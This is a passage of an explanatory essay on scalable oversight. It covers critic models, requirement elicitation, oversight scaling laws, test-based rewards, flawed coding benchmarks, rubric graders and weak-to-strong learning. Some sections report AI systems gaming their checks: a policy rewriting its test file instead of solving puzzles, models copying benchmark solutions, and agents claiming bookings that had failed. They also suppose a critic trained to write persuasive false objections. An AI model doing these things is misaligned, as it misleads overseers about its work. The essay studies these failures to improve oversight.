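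Suppose 900 of 1,000 programs are correct. A reviewer like GPT-4o with the longest prompt would object to about 659 of the correct programs and perhaps all 100 faulty ones, so 87% of its objections would be false. A rater who accepts 90% of the valid objections and only 20% of the false ones would still reject more correct programs (about 132) than faulty ones (90). GPT-4o is an old model, and newer reviewers probably raise fewer false objections, but better models also write better code, so there are fewer real flaws to find.

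Some of these criticisms are harder for a rater to check than others. Of 4,190 explanations for wrongful rejections, 48.2% were claims of a logic error, often without any input that would demonstrate it. Another 14.1% were complaints about a requirement that nobody had stated, and 13.2% were about a mistake at a boundary, such as the last item in a list. A rater can check an added requirement by rereading the prompt, and a boundary error by running the program on a short list. The assistant was supposed to spare raters from having to understand the algorithm, but they need that understanding to dismiss a vague claim that it skips a step.

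Checking a criticism is easier than finding a flaw when the criticism comes with something to test. A developer could require every objection to include a failing input or an exact quotation. Jin and Chen similarly suggest running the original program and the model's proposed fix on the same tests to see whether the fix changes anything that matters. But a strict rule would also reject objections about real flaws that nobody can demonstrate quickly, such as a rare bug whose triggering input the assistant can't construct.

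Jin and Chen didn't show the criticisms to human raters, and Saunders and colleagues' assistant wasn't trying to deceive anyone. An assistant trained with RLHF to write criticisms that raters like could learn to write persuasive false ones, for the same reason that a policy can learn to write persuasive wrong answers. Researchers could measure the effect on raters fairly easily by mixing invented flaws with real ones.

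Designing the assistance differently may make raters defer to it less. Shi and colleagues mention an earlier study of fact-checking in which raters relied on the AI system more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not its verdict. They also suggest asking raters for their own judgment before showing them any advice. That would at least record what raters first thought, and a developer could compare their judgments before and after the advice to see how often it led them to abandon a correct answer.

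### Asking people before the work starts

People can often say what they want even when they can't judge the finished product. Zhou, Xi and colleagues apply this idea to software in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026). Someone who wants a recipe-sharing website may not know how to specify it, or how to tell from the code whether it does what they wanted. Their system splits the project into a tree of small decisions and asks the user about each in turn, mostly with multiple-choice questions. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". It updates the remaining questions after each batch of answers and finally writes a requirements document for the model that will build the site.

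The researchers treated the features of 37 real websites as what the user wanted, and measured what share of those features ended up in the document.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool without questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

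The paper's headline 54% improvement is Gemini's relative gain over ordinary conversation. With Claude, the questions added about two points to the score that the coding tool Claude Code got without asking any. In these tests, another language model played the user, with the full list of wanted features in hand, and a third did the scoring. The researchers checked both against people, but a simulated user who knows exactly what the site should contain may answer more consistently than a real one.

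This approach avoids the need for judgement more than it improves judgement. Anyone can say whether visitors should need an account to read recipes, but most users will answer "don't know" when asked how the site should store passwords, which leaves the choice to the model. If the model chooses badly, the user is no more able to notice than before.

### When the model is far ahead

All of these aids should work less well as the gap between model and supervisor grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly this happens in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They had language models of different abilities play four games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. In one game the overseer looks for a hidden vulnerability in code, and in another it judges a debate. They measured ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, and fitted curves that predict how often the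 overseer succeeds.

A model that is 400 points ahead would normally win about 10 games out of 11. At that gap, the predicted success rate was 51.7% for debate and 10.0% for finding the vulnerability, and it fell further at larger gaps. These rates assume the best use of a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. How far oversight can extend depends heavily on the task, so a single figure would be misleading. The overseers were language models, and people may have different weaknesses.

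A chain makes each gap smaller but adds places to fail. If a developer splits a large gap into four steps and oversight succeeds 90% of the time at each, all four succeed only 66% of the time:

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

The person at the start of this chain only has to judge a model slightly more capable than they are. If they misjudge it, every later step relies on a model they should not have trusted.

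## Can training continue where people can no longer rate the answers?

With all of these aids, a person still judges each answer. Developers can also remove that step by letting an automatic check or another model score the answers, or by training on incomplete or unreliable labels and relying on the policy to generalise. People then have to understand the task at some other point, such as when they write the tests.

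### Rewards from tests

A verifiable reward is a training score from an automatic check, such as a test suite. For the median function, the policy might write eight versions, and the developer runs each on lists with known medians. A version that passes every test scores 1, any other version scores 0, and training makes the passing versions more likely. Nobody has to read the code, and a tidy layout doesn't raise the score.

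Someone still has to write the tests, and developers often reuse existing ones. In the process that *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes, a programmer fixes a fault in an open-source project and adds tests for it. The developer later restores the project to its state before the fix and asks the policy to repair the fault. The policy earns the reward if its repair passes the programmer's tests.

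Programmers write such tests to check their own fix, so the tests may reject a different fix that works just as well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports many examples in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark in METR's study of maintainers, which uses the same kind of task. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, so a working fix failed if it used any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

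The audit looked at the problems most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark. But it found about 82 faulty problems, which is at least 16% of the full 500. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was invalid. OpenAI had tried to remove faulty problems in 2024, when three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates to select the 500.

Tests that are too strict can also reward the wrong skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. In training, a common algorithm compares several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When the tests require an unstated name, the model learns nothing from the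 task if every attempt fails, and if one attempt happens to use the right name, training reinforces a lucky guess.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The best models passed 80.3% of the benchmark. Since at most 66% to 73% of the tasks were sound, at least 8 to 14 points of that score came from broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from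 the projects' histories.

The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. If the engineers were right, the agents overlooked many of the tests that would reward wrong answers.

### When wrong programs pass

A test suite can produce a false positive by accepting a wrong program, just as a rater can by approving a wrong answer. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports an audit of two public collections of coding tasks, in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong solution. Like a mistake that all raters share, these errors don't average out, because the suite accepts the same wrong program every time.

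Zhang measured how much harm this does. Zhang trained two groups of small models on the same 250 short Python tasks. One group earned its reward from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The original tests overstated the models' success by 8.37 points. In the main family of models, Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and found real bugs in about 48% of them.

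Yet the weak tests did little lasting damage. On new tasks, the group with more tests finished only 0.20 points ahead, and the study ruled out an advantage of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. Wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common during training, and untrained models already made the same mistakes. This fits the earlier example of a policy with plenty of right answers, where subtle errors barely increased. But the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

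A policy can do much worse if it can change the tests. In an experiment in *Right in the Right Way* (2026), the policy had to write a program that solved an arithmetic puzzle, but it could also rewrite the file containing the tests. The researchers based the reward on the rewritten file and measured real success with an untouched copy. The policy soon learned to change the tests instead of solving the puzzle. The researchers then added a second model that learned to distinguish the policy's answers from human demonstrations of honest solutions, and they also rewarded answers that looked human. After that, the policy seldom exploited the test file and solved almost as many puzzles as one trained on the untouched tests.

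The loophole in that experiment is easy to see, but larger projects have many that are less obvious. For *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, the researchers tested their own checks with submissions designed to earn the reward without doing the work. Their system rebuilds each program from its source code and runs it from an account that can't read the expected answers. It gives no reward if some tests fail to run, and it changes the values in public tests so that memorised answers fail. Each safeguard blocks a trick that somebody thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants a known loophole in each of 89 tasks so that researchers can count how often agents use it. As with planting bugs to test code reviewers, this can't measure how often agents find loopholes that nobody planted.

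Models can help repair weak tests, but they are poor judges of whether a repair worked. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a model wrote new tests to catch wrong programs that had passed the old ones, and a judge model decided whether each new test would catch its target. When the researchers ran the tests, 30 of the 61 approvals they could check were wrong. The judge also marked seven tasks as fixed, but only one was. The researchers could check the judge because they had a correct program and a wrong one to run.

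A proof checker can also supply the reward. Unlike tests, which cover only chosen inputs, a valid proof covers every case of a theorem. But someone has to settle the formal statement before training, or the policy could earn the reward by proving something easier, like the mistaken version of Goldbach's conjecture. And most tasks, such as advising a company on a new market, have no automatic check.

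### A rubric for answers that no test can check

A rubric, such as the physicians' criteria in HealthBench, can also supply a reward. A specialist writes the criteria once, and a grader model scores each answer by adding up the points for the criteria it meets. If a specialist spends two hours on a rubric at $120 an hour and the policy writes 1,000 answers to that prompt during training, the specialist's work costs 24 cents per answer. The careful code reviews discussed earlier would cost about $100 each.

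Imagine a user whose father takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. He has a mild headache, and the user asks which painkiller he can take. A doctor writes the following rubric:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen and aspirin raise the risk of bleeding | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Suggests a normal dose of paracetamol | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Says to get urgent help if the headache becomes severe or follows a fall | 2 | 2 | 2 |
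| Suggests checking with a pharmacist | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Answer A also recommends vitamin K tablets to reduce the risk of bleeding. Vitamin K counteracts warfarin, so this advice could give the father the clots the drug is meant to prevent. The doctor would notice the mistake immediately on reading the answer but didn't think of it when writing the rubric, so the grader can apply every criterion correctly and still give the answer full marks.

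The doctor could add a criterion about vitamin K, but the next answer might contain a different mistake. A general criterion, such as "contains no dangerous advice", would cover both mistakes, but the grader would have to know what is dangerous, which is the knowledge the rubric was supposed to supply. Rubrics therefore work best where a specialist can predict most of the mistakes an answer might contain.

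Graders can also apply a rubric badly. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that handled simulated customer requests. The researchers checked the final state of a database to determine whether an agent had succeeded. The grader saw only the transcript, in which an agent might confirm a booking that had failed. With a generic rubric, the grader passed 17.3% of the failed runs. The researchers then had a program repeatedly revise the rubric to match known outcomes, and the rate on new runs fell to 11.5%.

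This is weak evidence that the revision helped. The percentages correspond to 9 and 6 out of 52 failed runs, a difference of three runs. If the two rubrics were equally good, all three runs would favour the same rubric a quarter of the time. Overall, the two rubrics did not differ significantly in how often they matched the true outcome. The same 7-billion-parameter model acted as both agent and grader, so it may have missed its own typical mistakes. A stronger grader would probably do better.

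Even the lower rate could cause trouble on hard tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of its runs, and the grader passes 80% of the successes and 11.5% of the failures. Of every 1,000 runs, the grader passes 80 successes and about 104 failures, so more than half of the rewarded runs are failures. Quinn and colleagues didn't train an agent against their rubric. Such training would also favour the kinds of failure that the grader misses. Zhang cites a study in which exploitation of rubrics increased during training.

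Revising a rubric this way also requires known outcomes. The researchers had a database recording whether each request had succeeded, but for advice about a new market, nobody could say which transcripts the rubric should pass.

### Models that judge by written principles

People can give a model general principles, such as choosing the more honest answer, instead of writing a rubric for each prompt. The model compares pairs of answers, and its choices train a reward model as a rater's would. This is called AI feedback. Constitutional AI, from 2022, is a well-known version. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that constitutional AI still used an initial stage of RLHF.

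A principle doesn't give the judge knowledge it lacks. A model told to choose the more accurate answer still has to recognise which one is more accurate. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether models are worse at judging answers they couldn't have corrected themselves, in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*.

Researchers had Gemini 3 Flash insert four kinds of flaw into answers to 500 difficult questions, which produced 2,000 flawed answers. In one example, a command that deletes inactive accounts from a database became one that deletes all accounts. Gemini and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve each answer twice, once with a simulated user's comment about the flaw and once without. The comment raised the share of flaws fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini and from 42.7% to 77.9% for Qwen.

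To test Gemini as a judge, the researchers needed pairs in which only one answer was right, so they used 574 cases in which Qwen had fixed the flaw only after seeing the comment. They couldn't use Gemini's own answers, because both would be right where it had fixed the flaw with and without the comment. Among the 574 cases, Gemini chose Qwen's correct answer 87.7% of the time where Gemini itself had fixed the same flaw without the comment, and 72.2% of the time where it had needed the comment.

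Like a human rater, a judge that is right 72.2% of the time still gives a useful signal if its errors are random, but it gives no useful signal about flaws it consistently misses.

The researchers also had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge 205 pairs of Gemini 3 Flash's answers in which only the answer written with the comment had fixed the planted flaw. It chose that answer 54.6% of the time, though the rest were not all votes for the other answer because it could also call a tie. On real conversations, it chose the right answer 34% of the time. This figure is less reliable because the automatic check for whether an answer had fixed the problem matched people's judgments well on the planted flaws but often differed from them on real conversations.

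These results don't show that a model judges badly because it can't fix a flaw, since some flaws may be hard both to notice and to correct. Gemini 3 Flash also planted the flaws it later judged, which may have made the test easier or harder than judging flaws that occurred naturally. Still, the results give a reason to keep collecting human comments, because a user who says that a command deleted the wrong accounts provides information that a judge model may not find, whatever principles it follows.

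### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A policy might also learn from a supervisor who knows less than it does. Burns and colleagues studied this at OpenAI, using small models in place of people. They trained a small model on gold labels for a task, then had it label new examples, with some mistakes. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on gold labels to find out how well it could do. They called its accuracy the ceiling and measured success as:

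share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the result is 0.5. A result of 0 means the student only matched its supervisor, and 1 means the flawed labels worked as well as gold ones.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests that a student can outperform its supervisor if it already knows things the supervisor doesn't. Suppose a supervisor labels 100 median functions as right or wrong and makes 10 mistakes at random. Correctness explains 90 of the labels, and no other simple rule is likely to explain more. A large model that can already tell whether a function works therefore learns to label by correctness and surpasses the supervisor. But if all 10 mistakes are approvals of functions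 that fail on even-length lists, the rule "approve functions that work on odd-length lists" explains all 100 labels, and the student may learn the supervisor's mistake.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2. Burns and colleagues raised this share by also training the student to be confident in its own predictions when they contradicted the labels. With the largest difference in size between supervisor and student, the typical share recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing. They did better when the researchers first trained two models of intermediate size, each on labels from the model before it.

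The result was worst for reward modelling. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 90%, recovering 10% of the gap would bring the student to only 63%. Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the ratings, could raise the share recovered to between 30% and 40%, but only if the researchers stopped training at the best moment, which they needed gold labels to identify. Students that trained for longer often started to copy their supervisor's errors.

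Leike, one of the researchers, says in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this result is some evidence that RLHF will not scale. If people's ratings become like the small models' labels, training on them would leave much of a strong model's ability unused. He adds that people differ from small models, so this argument by analogy is not a proof.

People could turn out to be better or worse supervisors than the small models in the experiment. They can look things up, run code or decline to rate an answer they don't understand, which the models couldn't do. But Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be easy for a model trained on human writing to predict, and therefore to copy. In their experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, but that might not happen with human supervisors. Many of the language tasks had also probably appeared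 in some form in GPT-4's training text, so the students may have needed little help to do them well.

Burns and colleagues also didn't train a policy against any of these reward models, so they don't know how well one would hold up once training pushed a policy to exploit its weaknesses. Later work has tested weak-to-strong reward models on preferences that differ from those in their training data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) found that improvements on familiar data may not carry over.

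### Training only on easy tasks

Another option, called easy-to-hard generalisation, is to leave out the labels that people are likely to get wrong. A developer collects reliable labels for easy tasks only, then relies on the model to apply what it has learned to hard ones. For example, raters could judge 20-line programs, and a reward model trained on their ratings could then score 2,000-line programs.

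There is some support for this. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 paper by Hase and colleagues, *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data for hard tasks*. Leike describes the most extreme version as collecting ordinary human ratings and hoping that the model learns what people value. He was sceptical of this but thought researchers should test it.

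The main difficulty is that easy tasks don't distinguish correctness from approval. If raters are right about every 20-line program, "this program is correct" and "a rater would approve this program" predict the same labels. The two rules differ only on longer programs, where raters miss bugs, and the training data contains no such programs. Collecting more labels on easy tasks wouldn't help a developer find out which rule the reward model had learned.

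To test whether a reward model still works on answers people can't rate, the developer needs some hard tasks for which the correct rating is already known. These could be long programs with thorough tests, or programs in which someone has planted a subtle bug. If the reward model gives the planted bugs high scores, it has probably learned what raters approve of rather than what is correct. Low scores are useful evidence that it works, but the developer still has to assume that it would also detect bugs nobody knows how to plant.

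### Labels that a model writes for itself

Jiaxin Wen, who led the earlier experiment on misleading raters, also led *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which presents a method for training a model without human labels. The method assumes that a pretrained model already has concepts such as mathematical correctness and only needs training to use them consistently. It searches for a set of labels that fit together well according to the model itself.

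One of the paper's examples has four claims. Two of them say that lying is less harmful than honesty and the reverse. The other two say that cheating on a program's tests is less harmful than writing correct code and the reverse. Only one claim in each pair can be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. The model finds it most natural to favour both honesty and correct code, so that set scores highest. In general, the score is:

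U = α · P − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to the labels. I counts contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two. The method starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises one at a time while removing contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and, early on, some that lower it, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor set. The developer then trains the model on the finished labels.

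The accuracy of the trained models was as follows:

| Task | Trained on gold labels | Trained on people's labels | Trained on the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | – | 77.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 92.0% | – | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | – | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | – | 79.7% |

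The last result is the best evidence that the method can exceed human ability, because people were right only about 60% of the time on the same task. On the choice between answers, the test labels were the majority votes of four people, so the 68.0% shows that the model agreed with the majority more often than a model trained on individual ratings did, but not that it judged better than people.

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 comparisons, and the researchers used these to train a reward model, which they then used to train the assistant. On average, the assistant matched one whose reward model was trained on the human labels Anthropic uses in production. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and programming, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better. Both assistants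 were scored by a reward model that Anthropic uses for Claude 4 Opus, so the comparison measures how highly that model scored their answers, not how often the answers were correct.

The method fails when the model doesn't already connect the concept with the question. In one test, the researchers pretended to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. The model did no better than guessing, because it couldn't have learned this preference from its training and people would have had to tell it.

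A harder case is a model whose concept is coherent but wrong. A model trained only on 19th-century physics would probably label claims about the aether consistently. Each label would help to predict the others, so the method would give the false labels a high score. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that this kind of self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model already approximates the process that produces the data well. For a new subject, a developer can't confirm that the model meets this condition by checking how well its labels agree.

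Wen and colleagues still expect people to write the principles a model follows and to check that it interprets them as intended. They suggest using scalable oversight for that check, so someone would have to judge at least some of the answers, with help from a critic or another assistant.
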